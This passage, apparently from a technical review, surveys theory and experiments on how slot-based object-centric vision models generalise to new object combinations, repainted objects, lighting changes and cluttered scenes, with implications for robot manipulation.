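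If $a$ varies slightly while $b$ stays fixed, the terms in $b$ do not change, so $\varphi_1(h_1(a))$ and $A(a)$ must have the same slope. Every height $a$ occurs somewhere in the band, so the slopes agree over the whole range and the two functions differ by at most a constant image $c$. By the same argument, the functions of $b$ differ by $-c$. The constants cancel, so the equation holds for every pair, including $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$.

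A decoder that isn't additive could include an extra term that is zero inside the band and grows outside it. Such a decoder would fit the training images just as well but draw the pair (0.9, 0.1) incorrectly.

The encoder has no such protection. Imagine one that finds $a$ correctly but works out the second height from the first:

$$\hat b = a + \operatorname{clip}(b-a,\,-0.1,\,0.1),$$

where clip cuts off anything beyond the two limits. Inside the band this gives exactly $b$, so the reconstruction error in training is zero. For the pair (0.9, 0.1) it gives 0.8. The decoder could draw the scene correctly if it received the right slots, but a robot uses the encoder, and it would reach for the second object far too high.

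The third theorem closes this gap with an additional training loss, compositional consistency:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb E_{z'}\,\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z')) - z' \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat g$ is the encoder and $z'$ is a new combination of slots taken from training images. For example, $z'$ might combine slot 1 from an image with heights (0.9, 0.85) and slot 2 from one with heights (0.15, 0.1). By the second theorem, the decoder correctly renders the pair (0.9, 0.1). If the slots store the heights directly, the flawed encoder returns (0.9, 0.8), and the loss is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Training on this loss pushes the encoder toward correct outputs on pairs that no training image contains.

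When the reconstruction and consistency losses are both zero, the encoder identifies the objects in every combination. The slot for the first object is then $h_1(a)$ for every value of $b$, which is the isolation property from the first section.

### Tests on sprites and on Slot Attention

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorems on images of two sprites on a black background, each with a position, size, colour and shape. In the 100,000 training images, the two sprites were nearly alike in size, colour and height, with a horizontal offset to keep them apart. The unseen combinations came from the rest of the range. As predicted, a plain autoencoder with an additive decoder rendered new combinations well from the start, but its encoder needed the consistency loss to handle them. The compositional contrast fell during training without an explicit penalty, which suggests that ordinary training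 can produce compositional decoders, at least on scenes this simple.

Standard Slot Attention breaks two of the assumptions. Its decoder normalises the masks with a softmax across slots, so each slot's contribution to the image depends on the others. Its starting slots are random, so encoding the same image twice can give different slots, which makes the consistency loss hard to minimise. The table shows the effect of removing these obstacles one at a time, measured by $R^2$ on unseen combinations for predicting the true properties from the slots and for reconstructing the image. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both.

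| Version of Slot Attention | Properties | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also with the consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone made almost no difference because the encoder was still failing. The increase from 0.81 to 0.83 is also well within the variation between runs (the standard version had a standard deviation of 0.09). Most of the improvement in the properties came with the consistency loss. The assumptions are sufficient for good generalisation, but a model can do fairly well without them, since even the standard model kept much of the information about the objects.

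The experimenters kept only runs that separated the sprites on familiar combinations, which left five to ten runs per model. The numbers therefore measure how well a successful model generalizes to new combinations, but not how often training succeeds.

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that building the right restriction into the encoder, though simpler than adding an extra loss, is generally infeasible. Its main theorem applies when the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of properties. For two sprites with five properties each, the threshold is 1,000 pixel values, and a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288. Under this condition, the first and second derivatives of the ideal encoder at a given image can take almost any values, even though the generator obeys a simple rule. Some structure remains along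 the surface that the possible images form, but the designer does not know the shape of that surface at the unseen images.

The two remaining remedies are replay and search. Replay trains the encoder on recombined images, much as the consistency loss does. Search starts from the encoder's guess and adjusts the slots by gradient descent until the decoder reproduces the new image. Both improved generalisation in the paper's experiments, where encoders trained from scratch handled at most 8% of unseen animal–background pairs but at least 95% of unseen pairs of animals that never overlapped. If the first guess is poor, search may need many steps per image, which could be too slow for a robot arm. The standard training of Slot Attention and DINOSAUR includes neither remedy, so the guarantee for encoders does not apply to most slot models in use.

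### Objects that affect each other's pixels

Additivity is a strong assumption about real scenes. Suppose a cube's shadow halves the brightness of the table under it. On a light cloth, a pixel falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and on a darker cloth, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The cube's image would have to subtract 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so no fixed image for the cube gives the right sum. Similar problems arise with reflections, translucent objects and occlusion, where one object's position determines whether another is visible. The sprite experiments excluded overlapping objects for this reason.

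*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) relaxes compositionality but keeps additivity. Two objects may affect the same pixel as long as its value is the sum of their contributions. The generator must instead be "sufficiently nonlinear", because a purely linear one would allow the same kind of mixing as the height and hue example. The training set must be connected but need not be convex. In one test, two balls moved up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. An additive decoder scored 91.5 out of 100 for recovering the heights on the training region and 89.5 outside it, against 70.6 and 73.7 for a decoder without the additivity restriction. The guarantee for new combinations covers only the decoder.

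A later result allows limited interactions between objects. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, consider generators of the form

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f^k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha|\le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha.$$

The second sum contains products of properties from different objects. Each product has total degree at most $n$ and is multiplied by a fixed image $c_\alpha$. The proofs cover $n$ up to 2. The earlier theorems correspond to $n=0$ (compositional generators) and $n=1$ (additive generators).

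With two heights and $n=2$, the image can be $A(a)+B(b)+c\,ab$. Its slope in $a$ is $A'(a)+c\,b$, which is a straight line in $b$. At $a=0.5$, the training band covers $b$ from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to determine the line and extend it to every other $b$.

The conditions for recovering the objects on the training set are more demanding than before:

- Properties of different objects interact at most to order $n$, while the properties of one object interact more strongly. No split of an object's properties into two groups, even after a linear change of coordinates, may reduce the interaction between the groups to order $n$.
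- The derivatives of the generator satisfy a rank condition that rules out redundancy between objects.
- The training set is connected, has no infinitely thin parts, and meets a technical condition that lets a local result extend to the whole set.
- The model is smooth and invertible on the training images, and its own slots interact at most to order $n$.

For new combinations, the decoder must also remain invertible and keep its interactions to order $n$ outside the training set. The experiments didn't test this part of the theory, but they did show the benefit of allowing interactions. On rendered solids with reflections, Slot Attention with a slot-by-slot decoder failed to reproduce the reflections. The new model reproduced them and separated the objects about as well as Slot Attention did.

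The guarantee still does not cover moving shadows. Let $p$ be the cube's position, $q$ the brightness of the cloth, and $s(p)$ the fraction of light that reaches one table pixel. The pixel's brightness is $s(p)\,q$. For $n=2$, all third derivatives that involve both objects must be zero, including $s''(p)$, so $s$ would have to be a straight line in $p$. But $s$ falls over a short distance as the shadow's edge crosses the pixel, then stays low, so it is not a straight line. The edge of an occluding object causes the same problem.

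### Shifts outside the theorems

All of these guarantees concern new combinations, only one of the six classes of shift in the first section. The theorems can cover a scene that puts a cube on a cloth the model has seen only under other objects, if the cloth has its own slot. They don't cover a cloth pattern absent from training, as in the tablecloth test of Lou and colleagues, because the pattern is a new state of the cloth. For the same reason, they don't cover a new shape or a colour outside the training range.

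Lighting is harder still, because even a familiar lamp setting changes the pixels of every object at once, so the lamp cannot be one more slot in a compositional generator. An unusually dim setting is also a new state. The theorems hold only for a fixed number of objects, so they do not cover added clutter. Swapping two identical cubes leaves the image unchanged, so the image does not determine which cube is which, and the generator is not invertible.

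Applying the theorems to current models requires further assumptions. They cover models whose losses are exactly zero and do not bound the error when the losses are small. For models such as DINOSAUR, which reconstruct backbone features, compositionality would require each patch's features to depend on only one object, which is doubtful because the backbone mixes information across the image.

Even where a guarantee holds, it determines each slot only up to the re-encoding $h_k$, which can differ between training runs. One run might store a cube's position as $(x, y)$ and another as $(x+y,\, x-y)$. Both codes specify the position exactly, but a policy trained on the first would send the arm to the wrong place if it received the second. A slot may also mix position and colour. Within a single trained model, the choice of encoding need not matter, because it stays the same for every combination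 the theorem covers. But after retraining the slot model, one would generally have to retrain the policy or learn a translation between the two codes.

Gandhi and colleagues prove a narrower result about the properties inside a slot. They assume that each property follows a mixture of Gaussians, and that the slot is a sum of piecewise linear functions of the properties plus Gaussian noise. If two such models produce the same distribution of slots, their properties can differ only in order, scale and offset. Recalibrating a policy for these differences would be fairly easy. But the result assumes that the models share a distribution of slots, and two training runs related by a curved re-encoding usually will not.

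## Experiments that alter one object or the whole scene

Only experiments can show how slot models respond to changes that the theorems don't cover, such as a new colour or an unusually dim lamp. Dittadi and colleagues ran what is still the broadest controlled study. They altered either a single object or the whole scene, then checked both the masks and the contents of the slots.

### Six changes to synthetic scenes

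The study compared Slot Attention with three older models that divide a scene differently. MONet uses a recurrent network to cut out one region after another, and a second network to compress and redraw each region. GENESIS works similarly but also learns how the masks in a scene depend on each other, so it can generate new scenes. SPACE lays a grid over the image, detects objects near each cell, and uses a few separate slots for the background. The baselines were the single-vector autoencoders mentioned earlier.

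All five datasets contain small synthetic images. CLEVR has rendered solids on a grey floor, Multi-dSprites has flat shapes that can overlap, Objects Room has a few solids in a simple room, Shapestacks has towers of blocks, and Tetrominoes has three Tetris pieces on a black background. The models were trained only on the original images and then tested on the altered ones.

| Shift | What changed | Effect on FG-ARI |
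|---|---|---|
| New colour | Random change to one object's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Usually little |
| New shape | A triangle added to Multi-dSprites, which otherwise has squares, ellipses and hearts | Usually little |
| New texture | One object repainted in the style of Hokusai's *Great Wave* | Moderate drop in some cases |
| Occlusion | A grey square over 16% of the image | Usually small |
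| Cropping | The central two thirds of each side, enlarged to full size | Often a large drop |
| More objects | CLEVR scenes with more than the six objects allowed in training | About the same as occlusion |

### The altered object and its neighbours

When one object changed, the models usually still separated it from the rest. An exception was Slot Attention on Tetrominoes, where a new colour affected the masks. In many cases the reconstruction error rose considerably while FG-ARI hardly changed, meaning that the model had found the object but could not reconstruct it accurately.

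Similarly, probes trained on the original scenes predicted the properties of the unaltered objects about as well as before, but were often much less accurate on the altered object.

This failure is more serious than it may sound, because the probes were not tested on the property that had changed. The experimenters left out colour and material for a repainted object, and shape for the triangle. A repainted cube has the same position, size and outline as before, and a good description of it would preserve them, but in many cases the slot did not.

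Let $r$ be a probe that reads position, and let $g_j$ repaint object $j$. In the notation of the first section, one would like

$$r\big(S(g_j(x))_{\pi(k)}\big) \approx r\big(S(x)_k\big)$$

for every slot $k$. If slot $k$ holds some other object, this is isolation, at least as far as the probe can detect it, and it mostly held. If slot $k$ holds the repainted object itself, the condition is that its position code is invariant to colour, and this often failed.

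A robot with such a model might therefore locate the ball correctly after somebody repaints the cube next to it, but misjudge the cube's position. Its estimates would be good enough to avoid the ball, but not to pick up the cube.

The evidence for isolation has limits. A probe can still succeed when a slot changes slightly, so its success doesn't show that the neighbours' slots stayed the same. It is also unclear how much of the isolation is due to slots. The autoencoders showed a similar pattern, but their probes often performed so close to the best constant guess that Dittadi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them. Finally, the style transfer repainted only a foreground object, so the experiments didn't test a change of texture behind every object at once, such as a new tablecloth.

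### Changes to the whole scene

Cropping degraded the masks the most. It keeps 44% of the image and enlarges that part by half, so a cube 20 pixels wide becomes 30 pixels wide, and objects near the border are partly cut off or disappear. The training images probably contained few objects that large or that incomplete.

The occlusion result may be weaker than it looks. The grey square counts as background, which FG-ARI ignores, so the score would not fall if a slot merged the square with a cube. The two covering scores do penalise such a merger, and they also stayed fairly stable, although their trends were less consistent across datasets.

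SPACE handled extra objects very well, plausibly because its grid has far more slots than any scene needs. Slot Attention kept most of its FG-ARI but did not always represent the additional objects properly, even with more slots. Running more attention passes at test time seems to help. The plain autoencoders did surprisingly well, often drawing the right number of objects, though some had the wrong size, colour or shape.

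The probes usually got worse under all of these shifts, by about as much as they had for the altered object in the single-object tests. Isolation protects only the objects that are left unaltered, and a change to the whole scene alters all of them.

### Why retrained probes recovered little

A fixed probe can fail even if the slots are perfect, for example when images are cropped. Suppose a cube in CLEVR lies 20 pixels to the right of the image centre. After cropping, it appears 30 pixels to the right, although it has not moved in the scene. A slot that correctly records image position would store the larger number, so the old probe would place the cube too far right. A new probe could correct this by learning a new scale.

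For whole-scene shifts, retraining the probes helped slightly, but performance remained below its original level for all four types of probe that Dittadi and colleagues used. If the slots had stored the same information in a different code, at least the larger probes should have recovered most of it. More likely, the representation itself had degraded, because training had not constrained how the encoder handles such images.

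Some of the loss comes from missing information in the image rather than from the encoder, because no model can determine the shape of a cube that is mostly behind the grey square or outside the crop.

Retraining the probes brought no clear benefit after single-object shifts either, though this is weaker evidence because the new probes never trained on the altered objects. For whole-scene shifts at least, the result suggests that retraining only the policy may not be enough to repair a robot. If the slots no longer contain the cube's position, more demonstrations will not restore it, and the slot model has to be adapted too.

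### Objects grouped by colour

If every object has a single colour, a model can produce good masks by grouping pixels by colour, which gives nearly the same result as grouping them by object. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, removed this shortcut by repainting the objects of CLEVR and Multi-dSprites in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They both trained and tested models on these images, so the experiment tests whether models can learn to separate textured objects, but not how they respond to a distribution shift.

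MONet mostly failed to separate objects. Its slots grouped patches of similar colour from several objects, often far apart, a failure that Papa and colleagues call hyper-segmentation. In ordinary over-segmentation, several slots share one object, but no slot mixes objects. Hyper-segmentation is much worse for a robot because the slot for a red cube may also include the red stripes on a new tablecloth.

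Slot Attention sometimes split an object but did not merge distant ones. Its reconstructions were blurrier than MONet's, but its masks were better. A search over 36 settings did not fix MONet's masks, whereas a deeper encoder and decoder improved both Slot Attention's masks and its reconstructions. Changing only the slot size did not significantly affect either model's masks, though very large slots made Slot Attention unstable.

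Papa and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce shape and appearance. Slot Attention decodes both from the same slot, while MONet takes the mask from one network and the colours from another. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and no experiment changed only this feature. Raising MONet's penalty for disagreement between the two networks did not solve the problem.

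In the shift experiments, MONet reconstructed altered scenes rather well, and Dittadi and colleagues suspect that this is because it groups by colour. A model that reconstructs patches of colour can reproduce an unfamiliar object without recognising it as one object, so good reconstruction under shift is not evidence that the model separates objects well.

### Brightness, clouds and blur

None of the six changes altered the lighting or the camera. Drenkow and Unberath (2023) filled part of this gap in *RobustCLEVR* by rendering 10,000 CLEVR-like scenes with several kinds of corruption. They tested six older models trained on clean images, but did not test Slot Attention. The table gives mIoU in percent for five of the conditions. "Brightness" is a gamma change, which lightens or darkens the image without moving anything.

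| Model | Clean | Noise | Clouds | Brightness | Lens distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | 73.0 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 25.2 | 39.6 |
| IODINE | 66.2 | 67.1 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 42.1 |
| GNM | 61.0 | 58.0 | 35.4 | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| SPACE | 51.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 28.4 |
| GENESISv2 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| EfficientMORL | 20.7 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 15.5 | 15.3 |

Noise and ordinary blur had little effect, but when brightness changed, the two models with the best masks on clean images lost about two thirds of their score. GNM lost only a quarter and overtook both. Scores on clean images were therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave under different lighting.

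Drenkow and Unberath scored every image against the masks of its clean version, but lens distortion moves the objects, so even a model that outlined each object perfectly where it now appears would lose points. The table doesn't give enough information to correct for this. Motion blur has the same problem. Changing the brightness doesn't move the objects, so those drops are real failures of separation. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of three training runs for each model.

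Clouds lower GENESISv2's score by less than one point and SPAIR's by 15, but SPAIR's masks under clouds are still much better than GENESISv2's on a clear image. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), which estimates how strongly each imaging condition affects the score, also found, in a similar test, that GENESISv2 appeared robust to every factor but produced poor masks throughout.

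Drenkow and Unberath attribute the sensitivity to the training objective. A model trained to reproduce pixels must encode brightness and haze along with the objects, so a change in either can disturb the grouping. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it against models trained with a different objective.

They also added corrupted images to the training set, with each type making up 1% of it, and concluded that this generally reduces robustness. The evidence for that is weak, partly because there was only one run per condition. IODINE's score on clean images fell from 64.9 to 28.8, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the corrupted images. SPACE, trained on clean images alone, scored 12.3 in every condition, so that run had evidently failed too. For SPAIR, whose training worked both times, adding the corrupted images raised the score under changed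 brightness from 24.1 to 61.5.

### Adapting the model to each test image

If the encoder is at fault, it can be trained further on the new image. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2022) do this in *Test-time Adaptation with Slot-Centric Models* with a model called Slot-TTA. In training, the model learns to reconstruct scenes and to match human-provided or rendered object masks. At test time there are no masks, so it takes 150 gradient steps on the reconstruction error of a single test scene and then segments that scene. This resembles the search procedure in the previous section, except that it adjusts the network's weights and not just the slots.

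The table shows ARI before and after adaptation, here with the background included. The versions without labels were trained on reconstruction alone, as most slot models are.

| Training scenes → test scenes | Mask labels in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 objects → 16–30 objects | Yes | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 5–7 objects → 16–30 objects | No | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Simple blocks → chairs and tables (3D points) | Yes | 0.44 | 0.58 |
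| Simple blocks → chairs and tables (3D points) | No | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Plain solids → new shapes and materials | No | 0.15 | 0.37 |

With labels, the gains were large in the crowded scenes, where Slot-TTA started below Mask2Former, a strong supervised segmentation network that scored 0.74, and ended well above it. When the new scenes contained unfamiliar object categories but no extra clutter, there was little to gain, and ARI rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

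Reconstruction can improve the masks because each slot has to draw its own region. A slot that covers two objects tends to draw both badly, so reducing the error pushes the objects into separate slots. When the experimenters let the mask decoder bypass the slots and use the image features directly, adaptation on the chairs and tables lowered ARI from 0.42 to 0.33. Scenes also improved more when the gradients of the reconstruction and segmentation losses pointed in similar directions.

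Without labels, nothing ensures that a model divides the scene into objects. It can often reduce its reconstruction error by dividing the scene in some other way, for instance by colour. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that mask labels are essential for adaptation to work. Their results are less clear-cut, since the unlabelled model more than doubled its score, to 0.37, on the solids with new shapes and materials. That is still a poor segmentation, and the labelled model reached 0.68 on the same images after adapting.

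Using this method on a robot would face practical obstacles. In the crowded scenes, the model had several camera views with known positions and was scored on the same views it adapted to. On views it had not adapted to, ARI rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Adaptation took about 10 seconds per scene, compared with 0.1 seconds for a normal pass. That would be far too slow for every frame, but perhaps acceptable once after a change to the scene, such as a new tablecloth. The architecture also fitted COCO photographs poorly even with labels, which left adaptation little to build on.

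### Slot models with pretrained backbones

All of these experiments predate 2025, and nearly all used small models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes. Most slot models in current robot experiments build on a pretrained backbone, as DINOSAUR does. This could plausibly make them more robust to changes in colour and brightness, but the older results don't show whether it does.

The closest test of masks is by Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*. They trained DINOSAUR and two related models on COCO and applied them without further training to eight datasets, seven of which were new to the models. The masks transferred reasonably well. DINOSAUR trained on photographs worked on synthetic scenes, but training on synthetic scenes did not transfer well to photographs. Performance on new datasets levelled off at around 16,000 training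 photographs.

Didolkar and colleagues' results are encouraging for a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. However, a new dataset changes the objects, textures, background and lighting all at once, so we can't tell from the results which of these changes a model tolerates. They also set the number of slots to suit each dataset, which a robot facing an unknown amount of clutter could not do. They did not examine what the slots contained.

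More recent work does apply specific shifts to slots built on pretrained features, but measures only task success. Nazirjonov and colleagues report how often a planner succeeds after changes in appearance. Chapin and colleagues report how often a policy succeeds with new textures, lighting and distracting objects, as does *STORM* (2026), which introduces a slot model for manipulation. Success rates do not show which part failed when they drop, and they could stay stable despite damage that the task does not expose.

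No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the masks or probed the slots of a model such as DINOSAUR under controlled corruptions, changes to single objects or adversarial perturbations (small pixel changes computed to mislead a model). It would not be hard to repaint a single object, as Dittadi and colleagues did, and then probe DINOSAUR's slots for the positions of that object and its neighbours.

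Pretrained features depend less on colour than pixels do, so the repainted cube's slot may well be more stable than in the older models. But because the backbone mixes information across the image, the neighbours' slots, which were the most stable in the older results, might be less isolated.

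## Experiments with unseen combinations of familiar properties

Suppose a model trains on red cubes and blue balls and then has to describe a blue cube. The color and the shape are familiar, but their combination is new. The theorems on new combinations don't cover this case, because a blue cube is a new state of a single object.

If every cube in the training data is red and every ball is blue, the images don't determine whether the label "cube" refers to a shape or a colour. Experimenters therefore include many other combinations, such as green cubes and blue cylinders, and withhold only some, such as blue cubes. One might expect a representation that stores colour and shape separately to handle the missing combinations easily.

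### Disentangled codes for single objects

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this expectation on variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short, noisy vector and reconstruct the image from it. Some versions add a penalty that encourages disentangled codes. The images came from two standard datasets with one object per image: dSprites, which has white shapes on a black background, and 3DShapes, which has a coloured solid in a coloured room. On dSprites, the experimenters withheld images in three ways:

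- **One small region:** ellipses within a certain range of sizes and rotations in one corner of the image. This was one of 243 regions of the property space.
- **A pair of properties:** all squares in the right half of the image. Other shapes still appeared there, and squares appeared on the left.
- **A range of values:** all shapes in the right half.

The models reconstructed the withheld ellipses but failed on the other two tests, no matter how well their codes separated the properties. When a square appeared on the right, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with more disentangled codes drew a similar shape they had seen there. Even a decoder that received the true property values could not draw the missing squares.

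*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) criticises tests of this kind, including some by Montero and colleagues, for withholding only one corner of the property space, so that a test image can share all but one of its properties with a training image. This overlap makes the tests easier, which is a good reason to discount successes on them but makes failures more striking.

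These failures could have come from the encoder or the decoder, so Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes themselves in *Lost in Latent Space*. In typical models with highly disentangled codes, the encoder gave unseen combinations the wrong codes, often shifting them towards those of familiar combinations. Encoders trained directly on the true property values, without reconstruction, made the same kind of error. The errors were mostly in shape. On dSprites, the models usually kept the square's location but changed its shape, so a robot using such a code might reach for the right place but use the wrong grip.

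Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested a much wider range of models, training more than 2,000 with 17 approaches to predict the properties in an image. The training images covered about 30% of all combinations but included every value of each property. The table shows $R^2$, multiplied by 100, first for a random split of the images and then for unseen combinations. MPI3D consists of photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger.

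| Model | dSprites | 3DShapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (disentangled, no labels) | 78.2 → 0.1 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 79.4 → −6.2 |
| SlowVAE (disentangled, paired images) | 86.7 → 20.7 | 99.8 → 97.2 | 89.0 → −16.6 |
| Convolutional network (labels) | 82.3 → 33.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 34.7 |
| DenseNet (labels) | 92.2 → 65.4 | 100.0 → 99.3 | 100.0 → 44.0 |
| ResNet-101 (pretrained, then labels) | 95.7 → 43.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 37.0 |

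On MPI3D, no approach scored above 49 on unseen combinations. The disentangled models did worse than most of the ordinary networks, although the comparison is uneven because the ordinary networks could use labels to train the whole encoder. Among the disentangled models, better separation correlated with better predictions (0.63), so separation may help, but it was not enough to produce high scores.

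The failure on unseen combinations came from the disentangled codes, not from the small network that reads the properties from them. When Schott and colleagues gave this network the true properties as input, it reproduced them with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 on those combinations.

### Properties that share pixels

Networks succeed on 3DShapes because they can read each colour from its own part of the image, since the floor, the walls and the object are nearly always in the same places. Schott and colleagues did not withhold combinations that involved the object's shape.

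The 2022 experiments by Montero and colleagues support this explanation. Their models' success on unseen combinations depended on whether the two properties jointly determined the same pixels. On 3DShapes, the models failed when the missing combinations paired an object's shape with its colour, but succeeded when they paired the floor's colour with the wall's. On MPI3D, they also succeeded with new pairings of an object's shape and the background colour.

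A single pixel shows why this matters. Suppose a cube's corner covers the pixel and a ball in the same position does not. If $m(s)$ is 1 for the cube and 0 for the ball, $c$ is the object's brightness and the background is black, the pixel's value is

$$f(s,c) = m(s)\,c.$$

Suppose the training images show a dark cube, a dark ball and a light ball, with brightness 0.2 for dark and 0.8 for light. A pixel covered by the cube but not by the ball has values 0.2, 0 and 0 in these images. A model that adds the effects of shape and brightness would predict $0.2 + 0 - 0 = 0.2$ for a light cube, but the correct value is 0.8. The model has to learn that the object's brightness affects the pixel only when the shape covers it. Floor and wall colours can be combined without such a rule, because each can affect a separate set of pixels.

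Separate slots for the cube and the tablecloth solve part of this problem, but the cube's slot has to combine the cube's colour, shape and rotation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes interacting properties as the hard case for existing approaches.

### Slot Attention with missing colours and rotations

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, applied tests of this kind to Slot Attention. They withheld the pill shape in half of the colours on 3DShapes, and half of the heart's rotations on dSprites. They compared Slot Attention with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the variational autoencoder that uses a single vector.

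| Reconstruction error | 3DShapes, familiar → new | dSprites, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 1.63 → 9.76 | 1.50 → 3.06 |
| Single-vector autoencoder | 18.66 → 180.34 | 7.10 → 14.20 |

On 3DShapes, Slot Attention drew the missing pills well, with an error far below about 20, the level at which differences become visible. The result on dSprites is less clear. Slot Attention had the lower error, but both models' errors doubled. Slot Attention seemed to identify the heart and its rotation but did not draw them properly.

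Montero and colleagues suspected that withholding rotations had removed local details from the training images, such as the dip in the heart at a particular angle. To test this, they built a dataset of the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. These have only straight edges and right angles, so any rotation of one shape contains details that the model has seen in other shapes. They withheld half of the rotations for four shapes and used a simplified model with one slot, which separates the shape from the background.

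The model now drew the unseen rotations convincingly. It could also draw three new shapes, with an error of 2.63, compared with 1.29 on familiar ones. When six of the twelve shapes were missing from training, the error on those six rose to 6.37.

Reading the properties from the slot was much harder. Shape classification accuracy fell from 97.7% on familiar combinations to 49.9% on new ones, while the error in predicting rotation rose from 0.022 to 0.42, nearly as high as the single-vector model's 0.48. A slot can therefore contain enough information to redraw a shape, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar combinations cannot use reliably. A robot policy would probably face the same problem.

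The evidence is limited to one random seed per test and to images with a single object. A second slot model, SLATE, behaved similarly on 3DShapes and dSprites.

### Questions about scenes with several objects

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using slot models built on pretrained backbones. They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three styles and trained networks to answer questions about the images, such as what material an object is made of.

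Each object type is a full combination of properties. The CLEVRTex world has 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, which makes 192 types. Super-CLEVR has vehicles that vary in shape, size, material, colour and texture, while MOVi-C has 36 kinds of everyday object in 3 sizes. In each world, the experimenters reserved 20% of the types for testing. The easy, medium and hard training sets contained 80%, 40% and 20% of all types. These proportions made the Super-CLEVR task too easy, so its training sets contained 10%, 5% and 1% instead. Every training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image, so only the variety of objects differed.

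The dense features came from two backbones, DINOv2 (256 vectors per image) and SigLIP2 (196 vectors). The slot models, DINOSAURv2 and SigLIPSAUR2, compressed the same features into seven slots. A Transformer with two or five layers then received the image vectors and the encoded question and chose an answer. The table shows how many percentage points the slots gained or lost relative to dense features on the withheld object types.

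| World and backbone | Two layers: easy / medium / hard | Five layers: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, DINOv2 | +7.0 / +12.3 / +5.6 | −2.9 / +3.0 / +0.1 |
| CLEVRTex, SigLIP2 | +9.2 / +9.7 / +6.9 | −1.1 / +0.2 / +0.9 |
| Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 | −0.3 / +1.6 / +1.2 | −3.5 / −2.2 / +0.4 |
| Super-CLEVR, SigLIP2 | +1.5 / +3.7 / +1.8 | −3.8 / −4.4 / −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, DINOv2 | +1.0 / +1.1 / +1.6 | −0.8 / −0.4 / 0.0 |
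| MOVi-C, SigLIP2 | +3.1 / +2.6 / +1.6 | −0.4 / +0.4 / +0.7 |

With the small answering model, slots did better than dense features in 17 of 18 comparisons, with large gains on CLEVRTex. With the larger model, dense features did better in every easy comparison, and the two were nearly equal on the hard sets. The accuracies have no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point are best treated as ties. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in harder settings, which holds for the small answering model but not clearly for the larger one.

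Slots also require less computation, because the answering model has fewer vectors to process. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots' best accuracy, and with three times the computation it was 3.5 points ahead.

The raw accuracies are less impressive than the differences suggest. A model given only the questions scored about 42% on CLEVRTex, 45% on Super-CLEVR and 48% on MOVi-C. On the hard version of MOVi-C, dense features and slots both reached 54.0% with DINOv2 and the larger answering model, only six points above this baseline. On the hard version of CLEVRTex, with the smaller answering model, slots raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.6%, or from 8.4 to 14.0 points above the baseline.

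### Compression, slot count and training data

Having only seven vectors to process instead of 256 does not by itself explain the gains from slots. Two controls compressed the DINOv2 features to seven vectors without Slot Attention. One used k-means, which groups similar patches and averages them. The other used cross-attention, in which learned queries, trained together with the answering model, collect information from the patches. With the small answering model on CLEVRTex, k-means lowered accuracy by 16.5, 9.1 and 3.1 points relative to the full dense features on the easy, medium and hard sets, and cross-attention lowered it by 1.2, 4.8 and 2.3 points.

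K-means came much closer to the dense features when it used 128 vectors. In the opposite test, expanding the seven slots to 256 vectors with cross-attention usually made them less useful.

Accuracy also depends on the number of slots. Seven slots are enough for six objects and a background, but eleven worked better. With the larger answering model on CLEVRTex, the eleven-slot version of DINOSAURv2 scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, compared with 85.4%, 70.3% and 55.4% for DINOv2, so the dense features no longer had an advantage on the easy set. With only five slots, accuracy on that set fell to 71.9%, presumably because objects had to share slots.

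Kapl and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 1,024 to the full 40,000. On the easy version of MOVi-C, slots did better than dense features at every size with the small answering model. With the larger model, dense features caught up only at 40,000 images. With few images, both representations scored close to the question-only baseline, so a lead there does not indicate good scene understanding.

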